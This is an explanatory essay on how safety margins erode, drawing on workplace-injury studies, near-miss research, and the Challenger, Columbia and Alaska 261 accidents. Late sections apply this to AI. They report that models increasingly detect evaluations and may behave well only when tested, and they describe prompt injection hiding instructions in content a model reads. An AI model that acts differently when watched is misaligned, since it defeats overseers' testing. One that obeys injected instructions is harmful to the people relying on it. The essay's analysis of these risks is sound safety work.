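### Good times can be dangerous too

Safety can worsen when prices are high as well as when money is short. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found this in US metal mines, using three decades of world prices for 16 metals. These prices provide an unusually good test of cause, because a mine's safety practices don't affect the world price of its metal. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, its injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, so a 20% price rise would mean roughly 3% more injuries per worker. Government inspectors also found 0.13% more violations of health and safety rules for each 1% rise in price, including 0.05% more that they attributed to negligence or a wilful act.

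The explanation is that safety takes time, and when metal prices rise, an hour of training or a pause to check the roof costs more in lost output. Mines therefore hire more people, work longer hours and cut back on safety. Changes in hours and workers' experience explained only part of the rise in injuries.

Charles and colleagues then isolated the effect of money by looking at mines whose parent company also owns mines producing other metals. When the price of a sister mine's metal rises, the parent company has more cash to share, but an hour's output at the first mine is worth no more than before. In those cases, injuries at the first mine fell. So extra money alone made mines safer, while a stronger reason to hurry made them more dangerous.

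The cost gradient has two parts, pressure to work more cheaply and pressure to work faster, and one can rise without the other. A company is short of money in a slump and short of time in a boom. In metal mines, time pressure had the larger effect.

### From a budget target to a skipped inspection

Industrial safety specialists who talked to Cohn and Wardlaw repeatedly named budgets as an important obstacle to safety measures. Typically a company decides how much each plant may spend, and the plant can meet a short-term cost target by spending less on safety, without being told to. Hardly anyone would notice, because companies don't generally track safety spending separately.

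A lot of that spending is staff time. Members of a safety committee are away from production, so the plant has to pay overtime or hire more people to keep output level. Checks can also stop machines. Under lockout-tagout rules, for instance, nobody may use a faulty machine until someone has properly repaired it. These costs show up in the current quarter, while the benefit is an accident avoided, perhaps years later, and no one can convincingly estimate its value.

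A plant manager who is slightly over budget in November may put off an inspection until January. If the machine keeps running, the next inspection seems less urgent, and the plant may get a smaller budget the following year because it managed on less. Morrison and Wears simulated this loop. The sequence is plausible, but researchers using injury records see only the company's finances at the start and the people who got hurt at the end.

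Sometimes a safety margin erodes because of an explicit decision. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, partly blamed an explicit choice not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs. That looks more like a knowing trade-off than migration, though how much danger the decision-makers saw in the valve is a separate question.

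Caskey and Ozel think most managers lose sight of safety rather than weighing it up. They note that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in three settings: industries with strong unions, states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and companies that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a bad safety record. They think these conditions make the cost of injuries harder to forget. But a manager who coolly compared costs and benefits would react in much the same way, because injuries are more expensive in these settings. The injury statistics therefore don't distinguish Vaughan's amoral calculator from Rasmussen's well-meaning employee.

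### Tolerated violations and practical drift

Much of the evidence on the effort gradient concerns violations, which in this literature means deliberate departures from a procedure. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, points out that people usually mean no harm by them and sometimes have good reasons.

René Amalberti and colleagues described how violations spread in *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006). A hospital begins with rules that leave a safe working space. Pressures much like Rasmussen's two gradients then move everyday practice a little outside the rules. Staff and managers both benefit from the new way of working, so they tolerate it. After a while it becomes routine, people stop seeing it as a violation, and a few of them go further still. This adds to Rasmussen's diagram by explaining that managers who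 could push back often don't because they share in the savings. But it is a framework, and Amalberti and colleagues didn't measure how many violations become routine or how long that takes.

In the best-known case of this kind, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. Controllers on a US radar aircraft were responsible for both the fighters and the helicopters but did not intervene.

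Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organizations, reconstructed the events in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Over the operation's three years, each group had adapted its procedures to suit its own work. The helicopter crews, for example, were using a different radio frequency and identification code from the ones the fighters expected in that area. Snook called this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". It caused little trouble while the groups worked apart, but when they suddenly had to work together, each assumed that the others were still following the original rules.

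The operation over northern Iraq had no market or profit target, so the case suggests that local convenience can move an organization far toward the safety boundary even under little cost pressure. But this is one case, and Snook chose it because it ended in disaster.

### Counting shortcuts

*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey at two highly regarded children's hospitals. Staff reported how often they departed from procedure at three steps in giving medicine: matching the drug to the patient's record, checking the patient's identity, and documenting the dose. Violations were more likely in emergencies than in routine work, and they varied a lot between types of ward but not between the two hospitals. This is roughly what Rasmussen would expect, since the same kind of work under the same pressure led to similar shortcuts in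 different places. But the survey relies on what staff were willing to admit, and skipping a step in an emergency may be the right thing to do.

Studies of crowded wards measure something closer to harm. *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain* cites research in which patients who developed sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in hospital faced treatment delays of up to 3.6 hours as their wards filled. In more than 17% of overstretched wards, missed checks of vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, were common. These figures show overloaded wards failing to do their work, which is related to the effort gradient but not quite the same, because a nurse who misses a check while there are two emergencies next door hasn't really chosen an easier method.

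Definitions are another difficulty. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of the research, found that fewer than 30% of studies defined the term "workaround". Some definitions treated workarounds as unsafe behaviour, and others as a way to get patients what they need despite a bad system. If researchers don't agree on what they are counting, it is hard to say whether workarounds are more common than they were five years ago.

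The largest numbers on workload come from Caskey and Ozel's study of earnings forecasts. They found that production per employee was higher in companies that just met their forecast. In those companies, a 10% increase in production per employee went with about 1% more injuries, compared with the other companies. They suggest that employees were working faster or longer hours, and that safety precautions take time.

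These snapshot studies suggest that people take more risks, or leave more undone, when they have too much to do. Rasmussen's effort gradient is the stronger claim that people keep finding easier ways of working even when their workload stays the same. Testing it would require following the same procedure in the same place for several years, which none of these studies did.

### Rasmussen's model in a crowded hospital

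Williams (2011), in *Developing a System Resilience Approach to the Improvement of Patient Safety*, came closest to observing Rasmussen's model in practice. A former hospital chief executive, he did fieldwork in two English public hospitals in winter, when demand for beds is high. He added a fourth boundary, for government targets, to Rasmussen's three.

In one episode Williams describes, an outbreak of norovirus, a stomach virus, hit a hospital that was already busy. The hospital opened extra beds, placed more medical patients on wards meant for other specialties, and avoided cancelling planned operations. Each step kept the hospital away from one of the boundaries, but staff had more to do and patients were more likely to be on a ward that wasn't set up for them. During a surge in emergency admissions after Christmas, the limit of what staff treated as acceptably safe also moved. Williams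 concluded that part of the risk came from staff getting used to falling standards.

Williams also found that drift was only one of the ways a hospital could get into trouble. It could also tip or collapse when overcrowding caused more overcrowding, which resembles going solid. This is a useful correction because gradual migration and sudden overload probably need different remedies. However, Williams set out to develop the model and did not test it against a rival. *Exploring patient safety risk in an emergency ward for substance use* did not do so either, and took Rasmussen's theory as the inspiration for its study of how staff respond to workload. Researchers who enter a ward with Rasmussen's diagram in mind will probably find a way to describe what they see with it.

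In *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows*, managers told interviewers that whenever their hospitals added beds or staff, demand soon used them up and occupancy returned to its earlier level. Rasmussen had warned that people use up extra margin in this way. Running a hospital very full may not even save money, because patients move through it more slowly and it can end up treating fewer of them.

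### Which gradient has the better evidence

The evidence is much stronger for the cost gradient than for the effort gradient. The cost evidence comes from thousands of workplaces in many industries, and a few of the studies use changes in prices or cash that the companies didn't choose. Most find that injuries rise within a year or so when money gets tighter or output becomes more valuable, though the effects are modest and the largest airlines may be an exception. This falls well short of showing a steady drift toward a limit, and most of the studies count injuries to workers, which may not track the risk of a disaster. The evidence for the effort gradient consists of a convincing description, one famous case and a number of surveys, and very little of it could show cause.

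Nobody has yet shown that cost and workload pressure combine as Rasmussen proposed, so that the shortcuts that last are mostly those that save both money and effort. *Healthcare Industry Incentive Structures Pressure System Operators*, by Stringfellow, Dierks and Leveson, gives a good example of how this might happen. A hospital that needs revenue books more operations without adding staff. Surgeons who can't get through the list work faster, or do without an anaesthesiologist and direct a nurse to manage the anaesthesia. This saves the surgeon a long wait, and the hospital allows it because it saves money. In the paper's computer simulation, complications keep rising, and they rise faster when insurers stop paying to treat them, because the lost income leads the hospital to book still more operations. Like the shipping simulations, this one isn't evidence about real organizations.

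Caskey and Ozel come closest to having real data on both pressures. In companies that just met their forecasts, heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending were each associated with more injuries. This doesn't show that the two pressures together do more harm than the sum of each alone. To test that, researchers would need to compare workplaces that are short of money, short of time, short of both and short of neither. The metal mines in a boom are short of time but not money, and more people get hurt there than in normal times.

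## Why the safety boundary is hard to see

Researchers could detect a shrinking margin in the studies of injuries and profits because they pooled thousands of workplaces over many years. A manager has one workplace, and in most years nothing serious happens there. Rasmussen gave two reasons why such a manager may not notice the safety boundary getting closer. When one barrier is breached, the remaining barriers hide the breach, and one person's safe limit depends on how much margin others have already given up. Simple arithmetic shows how strong both effects can be.

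### Losing one barrier out of three

Suppose an operation has three barriers, and each fails once in every 100 demands, meaning occasions when it has to work. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 demands, or once in a million. Now suppose one barrier stops working and nobody notices. An accident then needs only two failures, which happens once in 10,000 demands. At 1,000 demands a year, the results look like this:

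| Barriers still working | Accident rate per demand | Average time between accidents | Chance of five years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 years | 99.5% |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 10 years | 61% |
| One | 1 in 100 | about 5 weeks | practically zero |

An operation that loses its first barrier becomes a hundred times more dangerous, but will probably still run for another five years without an accident.

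Those five quiet years are weak evidence that the barrier is intact. If a manager started out thinking it equally likely that the barrier was working or lost, a clean record should lower her estimate of a loss from 50% to about 38%. That is reason to worry slightly less, but not to stop worrying. She would probably have no reason to start as high as 50%, since people don't usually suspect a barrier that has never given trouble.

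The arithmetic also bears on Rasmussen's other reason. Suppose an officer is thinking of skipping his check, one of the three barriers. If the other two are in place, skipping it raises the risk of an accident from one in a million to one in 10,000. If a colleague has already dropped hers, skipping his raises the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a hundred times the increase. His own work looks the same in both cases. If both of them skip their checks because they assume the other two barriers will catch any mistake, both believe the accident rate is one in 10,000 when it is one in 100.

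In the table, losing the first barrier has almost no visible effect, but losing the second leads to an accident within weeks. Rasmussen warned about this kind of abruptness. Since people tend to use up any extra margin, he thought a safety improvement could leave them worse off if the redesigned system gave them less room to recover.

The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the barriers being independent. If on one day in 10,000 the whole crew is too exhausted to do any of its checks properly, the accident rate is about one in 10,000 even with all three barriers in place. Five years without an accident wouldn't reveal that the barriers aren't independent either.

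### What a clean record can show

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge a record with no accidents. After n trials without an accident, the true accident rate is probably below 3/n. If the rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

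In the example, five years give 5,000 demands without an accident, so the accident rate is probably below 3 in 5,000, or about one in 1,700. The record can't establish more than that, and it is equally consistent with two or three working barriers. The company would need 30 years without an accident to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, and 3,000 years to show that it is below one in a million.

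A larger operation collects evidence faster. A fleet of 100 ships would need 30 years instead of 3,000, if the ships and crews were similar enough to count as one operation. But the rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, and migration changes them. The early years of a long clean record come from a time when the operation had more staff and more checks, so they may not show how safe it is now.

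The rule of three shows why a company can't demonstrate a very low accident rate by operating safely for a while. The company has to analyse its safety barriers, as engineers do for reactor meltdowns, and the analysis is only as reliable as its assumptions about how the barriers fail.

Checking the barriers directly gives much better information than waiting for accidents. In the example, a working barrier fails about ten times a year and a lost one fails every time, so a few tests would tell them apart. Counting near misses also helps. When all three barriers work, two fail on the same occasion about once every three years, leaving only one to prevent an accident. When one barrier is permanently lost, the company is down to its last barrier about 20 times a year, so anyone counting these occasions would see the change within a couple of months.

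### Near misses that reassure people

Counting near misses helps only if people treat them as warnings, and a series of experiments suggests that they often don't. In this research, a near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. A company that assesses its managers this way would reward people who took a bad risk and were lucky.

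Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect later choices. In one experiment, all participants saw the same data on past failures, but only some also read about earlier near misses. Those who did were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure. Lowering that estimate slightly can be rational, like the manager's move from 50% to 38%, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this didn't explain the riskier choices. They suspect that the feeling of risk comes from association, while an estimate of probability comes from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

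Expertise doesn't seem to give much protection against complacency after a near miss. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied both members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. According to Newswise, participants in both groups who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. An article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, argues that safety professionals are almost alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. Both could be true, since someone may be alert to near misses in a factory because reporting them is part of the job, and still be as complacent as anybody else about a storm.

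How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimated later dangers when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. They call this a "resilient" near miss, because it makes the system look robust. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people notice how close the disaster came. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people told about a previous hurricane that had done no harm took fewer precautions than people who knew of no earlier storm. A near miss with obvious harm didn't have this effect. Hearing about the harmless storm made people more optimistic in general but didn't change their appetite for risk.

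If this carries over to companies, the most misleading near misses are those that leave no visible trace, such as when a ferry sails with its doors open in calm water and arrives on time with no dent and no wet cars. But most of the experiments asked people to make hypothetical choices, often about their own homes, and a company, unlike a household, can have incident reports and a safety department. A study of real evacuations also found less complacency. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes how Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after some residents had evacuated, which gave them a good reason to ignore the next warning. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions.

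Airlines face the same problem on a larger scale. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied near misses in aviation. According to Georgetown University, they argue that apparent success leads decision-makers to settle into established routines and search less for improvements. People who count a near miss as a success would therefore look less for the faults that caused it, as well as take more risk.

### Trimming until something breaks

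Safety margins can also shrink because people learn from success. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) made this argument in *CHALLENGER*, after the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers and managers pursue partly conflicting goals while both try to learn from experience. Each success makes them more confident of the next, so precautions that once seemed necessary begin to seem wasteful. They trim these precautions, succeed again, and trim further, a process Starbuck and Milliken call fine-tuning. Each adjustment slightly lowers the odds of success, and the process continues until a serious failure.

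A clean record can be badly misleading in these conditions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company starts with a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in its first year and cuts back enough after every accident-free year to double the risk. After seven years, about 88% of such companies would still have had no accident, but their risk in the eighth year would be 12.8%, or 128 times the starting level. Only about 28% would get through ten years without one. Among these companies, those with the longest clean records are in the most danger, though an insurer or a board of directors would naturally assume the opposite.

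In Starbuck and Milliken's fine-tuning account, success changes people's beliefs about the probability of future success. In Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments, people felt safer even when their estimate of the probability stayed the same. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers misjudge the probability, showing them the rule of three might help. If their estimate is roughly right and they feel safe anyway, more statistics probably won't change much, and a vivid account of how close the last near miss came to an accident might work better. Both processes could easily operate in the same company.

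Fine-tuning isn't always a mistake. Designers often include more margin than a job needs because they don't know how much it needs, and experience is a sensible way to find out. A company that never trimmed anything would probably go out of business. The claim that fine-tuning continues until something breaks seems too strong as a general rule, since the accident rate of US airlines fell for three decades while they learned from a great many successful flights. But airlines also had frequent small failures to learn from. Fine-tuning is most dangerous when nothing short of a disaster clearly shows that too much margin is gone.

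### Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe

There is no accident record from which to estimate the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe. Companies have plenty of data on ordinary faults, such as wrong answers or broken code, because many people use the models every day. But they can't infer much from a low rate of wrong answers about the chance that a model helps someone cause an epidemic or that an agent escapes its developer's control. Each new model also differs from the last, so even if one model runs for a long time without a serious accident, that is weak evidence about its successor.

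Developers rely on tests instead, and the safety limits they set for themselves depend on the results. If testers run an agent through 10,000 tasks that tempt it to do something seriously harmful, and it never does, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. If customers then give it a million similar tasks, that result is compatible with up to 300 failures. The testers could run more tasks, but running ten times as many takes roughly ten times as much computing power, and someone still has to check whether the results that looked harmless really were.

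This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish between the two, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, those tests provide no information about how it behaves otherwise. If it recognised 9,000 of the 10,000 tasks, only the other 1,000 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

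People also behave differently when they know they are being checked. A ferry crew will probably close the doors with particular care when an inspector is on board. The inspector can get round this by turning up unannounced or by looking at records from other days. An AI tester can try to make the test look like real work, but this gets harder as models get better at spotting the differences. The tester usually can't be sure which tasks the model recognised as tests, and so can't tell how many of the results, if any, show how it behaves in real work.

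## Normalization of deviance and gradient-driven migration compared

For years before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, engineers had found damage in the rocket boosters of returning shuttles, measured it and reported it, but NASA kept launching. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan explained this as the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept, case by case, a warning sign it once treated as unacceptable. An operation can also get close to the safety boundary without anyone seeing a sign of trouble.

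### How the damage became acceptable

Each solid rocket booster was built in sections, and rubber-like O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring as backup. The design specification allowed no damage to the rings, so the booster did not meet NASA's own standard when gas eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight.

Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint could stand that much erosion, and set a numerical limit. The next missions came back safely, and the decision became a precedent. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes this sequence repeating for years. Engineers first treated damage as a possible danger, then analyzed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and a safe flight seemed to confirm their analysis. The range of damage that engineers thought their experience covered grew like "an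 elastic waistband", in the words of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad. Gas eroded the primary ring and reached the secondary ring, which meant the joint had nearly failed. Engineers realised they needed to know how cold affected the rings. But the erosion was no worse than they had seen before, the secondary ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so testing got a low priority. A year later, with freezing weather forecast for Challenger's launch, they still had no data.

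Other incidents looked less serious than they were, but for different reasons. Several undamaged flights would follow a damaged one, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. When damage became frequent, people stopped finding it remarkable.

Vaughan then asked why NASA kept flying with the problem instead of stopping to fix it, and attributed this to a "culture of production". The White House and Congress had cut the agency's budget, and its leaders sped up the launch schedule to secure further funding. Managers and engineers had similar training and regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. One manager told her that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because an expensive booster sank if a parachute failed, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

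Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy to explain why nobody outside the group corrected its judgement. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but the people meant to check the engineers relied on those same engineers to interpret it. Before each launch, the risk assessment went through four levels of review. At the lowest, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the presentation was two pages long, took ten minutes and no longer included the contradictory data. Outside safety inspectors visited rarely and learned only of problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious.

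### Why Vaughan rejected the gambling explanation

The presidential commission that investigated the accident mostly blamed managers, concluding that they had broken rules and held back bad news under schedule pressure. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the launches to Russian roulette because NASA flew with damaged seals after getting away with it the last time.

Vaughan believed this at first. She had picked the case as an example of misconduct by an organization that wasn't seeking profit. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared three of the most controversial alleged violations with NASA's procedures and found that all three had followed the rules. For example, after serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it before every remaining flight that year. The commission thought he had ignored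 the constraint, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording an extra engineering review. The commission was also shocked to find "acceptable risk" written on the boosters' charts, but the phrase appeared in paperwork for parts all over the shuttle.

This doesn't settle what people believed, because a manager can knowingly take a risk and still complete the paperwork. It is more relevant that the engineers who argued against launching Challenger had written the earlier assessments that accepted the erosion, and that they had once initiated a two-month launch delay, so objecting was possible. Of the 15 working engineers in the final discussion, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch, which made the discussion look more like a contest between good engineers and bad managers.

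Vaughan's account is least convincing about the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued in a teleconference that it was too cold to fly. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Vaughan argues that the participants were repeating the old pattern of explaining away anomalies. But by then the managers had heard an explicit warning from people who knew the joint well. Even if they thought the warning was weak, it is harder to argue that nobody knowingly took a risk.

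Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly, told Vaughan after reading her draft, "You make us sound like puppets." None of her other interviewees disputed her interpretation, but this gives it only limited support, since most people would rather have made an honest mistake than gambled with seven lives.

### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth. Foam had come off its fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and hit the wing. Foam may have come off on every mission. NASA had expected from the start to replace damaged heat-protection tiles after each flight and had budgeted for it, so engineers treated foam damage as a maintenance issue. They called repeat cases "in-family", meaning within their experience.

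In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower status than similar earlier events and later moved the deadline for corrective action to after Columbia's flight. They were trying to meet a February 2004 date for the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers had normalized foam damage in the same way as O-ring erosion. It rejected the comparison with Russian roulette because a player knows that death may be imminent. The Board still held individuals accountable, but it didn't think that replacing them would solve NASA's problems.

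This isn't independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she testified to the investigators, joined their staff and wrote a chapter of their report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006). Her 1996 book is better evidence, because it ended by warning that NASA was again cutting budgets and that the unreformed system would produce another accident. She gave no date, and an experimental spacecraft that flies often enough will probably have another accident anyway, but she did identify the conditions under which the second accident happened.

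### What moves, and what moves it

Vaughan and Rasmussen both describe reasonable people approaching disaster in small steps, but their accounts differ in several ways.

| | Normalization of deviance | Migration |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The group's definition of acceptable risk | The operating point |
| What drives it | Precedent and the interpretation of evidence | Pressure to save money and effort |
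| Visible warning signs | Necessary, since people must have something to explain away | Unnecessary |
| Competition | Unnecessary in principle | Unnecessary if the effort gradient is strong enough |
| Remedy | Clearer signals, and reviewers who don't answer for the schedule | A visible boundary, and practice at coping near it |

The two accounts are most similar in Cook and Rasmussen's description of the marginal boundary, which moves outward each time people cross it without harm. But in their model, pressure pushes the organization across the boundary, whereas at NASA the hardware crossed it. The O-rings eroded although nobody had skipped a check that day, and the engineers then had to decide what the erosion meant.

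Schedule pressure alone can't explain the decisions about O-rings. Under the same pressure, NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, when it found a clearly dangerous problem such as a cracked fuel duct. Pressure kept the shuttle flying only when engineers had already judged a problem to be minor. But it also affected which problems people examined closely, as with the manager who worried about parachutes. So Vaughan's account is incomplete without something like a cost gradient in the background.

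Normalization of deviance produces documents, because somebody has to analyse the anomaly and record why it is tolerable. An investigator could in principle read them in order and see the accepted limit widen. Migration may leave hardly any record, since a skipped check that would have found nothing looks the same afterward as one that somebody carried out. The shuttle's foam strikes were an intermediate case, because the damage was visible but engineers hadn't written worried memos about it as they had about the O-rings.

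Neither account requires a commercial market. NASA wasn't run for profit, though it had to compete for a share of the federal budget. Vaughan found a similar pattern of mixed, weak and routine warning signs in couples who separate, where the partner being left notices too late. Migration needs some steady pressure, but that pressure can be convenience, as in the practical drift that Snook found before the Black Hawk shootdown.

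Rasmussen's remedy, making the boundary visible, might not have worked at NASA, where the engineers thought they already knew where it was. They needed someone who could challenge that belief. The Columbia investigators therefore recommended a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Vaughan's *System Effects* also recommends bringing in sociologists and anthropologists to study an organization's culture, and replacing them every year before they too begin to find it normal.

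Such remedies are hard to carry out. When NASA commissioned a study of its culture after Columbia, it wanted data within six months and a transformed culture within three years. Only 40% of staff answered the survey. According to Vaughan, the contractor then focused on training managers to listen and engineers to speak up, and left out schedule pressure and the agency's structure.

### Dekker's drift into failure

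*Why we need new accident models* (2004), by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, combines the two accounts under the name "drift into failure". Scarcity and competition push an organization to save, as in Rasmussen's account. Each saving that does no visible harm then becomes the norm against which people judge the next one, as in Vaughan's. The organization therefore moves toward the safety boundary because of pressure, and doesn't move back because its earlier savings have become normal.

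Dekker's example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 airliner that crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A motor in the tail turned a long screw through a nut to tilt the horizontal tail. Without enough grease, the screw wore away the nut's thread until the thread failed and the pilots couldn't control the aircraft. Over the years, the airline had greased the part and measured its wear less often.

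| Period | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

After 1985, no single step lengthened the greasing interval by more than about 60%, but by 1996 the interval was more than seven times the original. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators developed the maintenance guidance, and the US regulator agreed to the longer gaps between wear checks.

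Migration explains this case better than normalization does. Each extension saved the airline a measurable amount of time, while the thread wore away out of sight. Mechanics didn't have to record the wear they measured, so no one could see a trend and explain it away. Normalization explains the O-rings better, because engineers saw the damage grow and accepted it each time.

One episode in the Alaska case does resemble the normalization of deviance that Vaughan describes. In 1997, a check found the wear exactly at the permitted limit, and the rules didn't make clear what to do. The airline's maintenance base had no replacement part in stock. After several shift changes, a repeat check gave a better reading, and the airline put the aircraft back into service.

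Dekker writes that nobody broke any rules. That may be true of the longer service intervals, but the screw recovered from the sea showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service. He is more persuasive about incident reports. Mechanics greased the part at night, sometimes in the rain, reaching through panels with barely room for one hand. They always worked this way, so they had no reason to report it. Recording the wear measurements might have revealed the danger, which a count of near misses would probably not have shown.

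Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* attributes to Dekker the view that the safety boundary in complex systems keeps moving and is essentially unknowable until the crash. That seems too strong for his own example, where an instrument could measure how much thread was left. Dekker's remedy is resilience, an organization's ability to recognise the boundary, steer back from it and recover if it loses control. This also seems to require that people can sometimes tell where the boundary is.

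### When the money comes back

The two accounts should lead to different predictions for an organization whose budget suddenly improves. If migration is right, the cost gradient weakens, so the operation should move toward the boundary more slowly, or even move away from it as managers restore staff and checks, though the effort gradient would remain. If normalization is right, more money changes little, because people already consider the risk acceptable and see no reason to spend money on reducing it. Newcomers learn the accepted limit as part of the job.

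NASA's funding rose after Challenger and then fell again, and according to Vaughan, the number of safety staff rose and fell with it. The agency also reviewed every item on its list of critical parts and fixed what it could, but it kept treating foam damage as a maintenance matter, as it had since the first shuttle flight in 1981. So migration seems to describe the changes in staffing, and normalization the treatment of foam. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single agency whose better funding didn't last, and which had other reasons to hire safety staff after a disaster.

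Cohn and Wardlaw found that workplace injuries fell when companies received extra cash, which is consistent with migration. Perhaps the difference lies in the type of hazard. Plant managers already know that a missing machine guard is dangerous and may lack the money to replace it.

Vaughan argues that NASA relapsed mainly because political and budget pressures returned, and that blaming forgetfulness overlooks those pressures. Her view here is quite close to Rasmussen's.

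### Two uses of the term for AI

Since 2025, writers have applied Vaughan's term to AI, but not always to the same people. The security researcher Johann Rehberger uses it for vendors and other organizations that trust unreliable systems. He argues that companies increasingly let a language model's output trigger important actions without a person checking it. The model may not follow its instructions, especially if an attacker has hidden other instructions in something it reads (prompt injection). Usually nothing bad happens, and organizations relax their checks because "it worked last time". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Rehberger at length and worries that nobody will take prompt injection seriously until it causes a headline-grabbing loss.

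This resembles the near-miss experiments, in which people felt safer after a lucky escape. It is less like the NASA case, because many unconnected companies are making these choices, with no shared engineering standard and no review board to approve each exception. An employee who stops checking a model's output may just be saving effort, and Rasmussen's account explains this without assuming that the employee's view of what is acceptable has changed.

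In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the term to frontier AI developers themselves. They argue that competition makes safety work look like an obstacle and that each uneventful release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on releases, and the companies write and enforce most of their own rules. Because normalization works through procedures that people follow, a company could complete every required safety test and still drift.

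Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence, such as safety researchers resigning and companies revising their policies, is also what one would expect from organizations that are learning. They add that people in AI safety are much more aware of such risks than NASA was, but argue that awareness doesn't prevent normalization when the organization stays the same.

Another difficulty is that NASA had a design specification that the O-rings violated, whereas AI developers often have no settled standard to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues see this as an additional danger, since whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may well be true, but a norm that never formed isn't the same as one that people gradually abandoned. Barkett and colleagues also stretch the term to cover the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which sounds more like practical drift.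 By their account, operators there handled small faults informally without systematic reports, whereas NASA's engineers documented the O-ring damage for years.

Barkett and colleagues propose examining successive versions of the companies' safety policies to distinguish learning from normalization. Changes should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, and competitive events if they are normalizing deviance. But a company that loosens a rule because a rival has released a model is responding to the cost gradient, so this result would support migration at least as well as normalization. NASA widened its limits on O-ring damage after flights came back with more damage. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a type of test result that first alarmed staff, but that they began to record as expected after analysing it and releasing several models without harm.

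## Can a drift explanation be tested?

It would be hard to tell normalization of deviance from migration with the test that Barkett and colleagues propose for AI companies. Critics of drift explanations have a more basic complaint, that a patient writer can describe almost any accident as drift. Safety researchers have tried to answer this complaint by checking Rasmussen's ideas against disasters in other fields.

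### Walkerton and BSE

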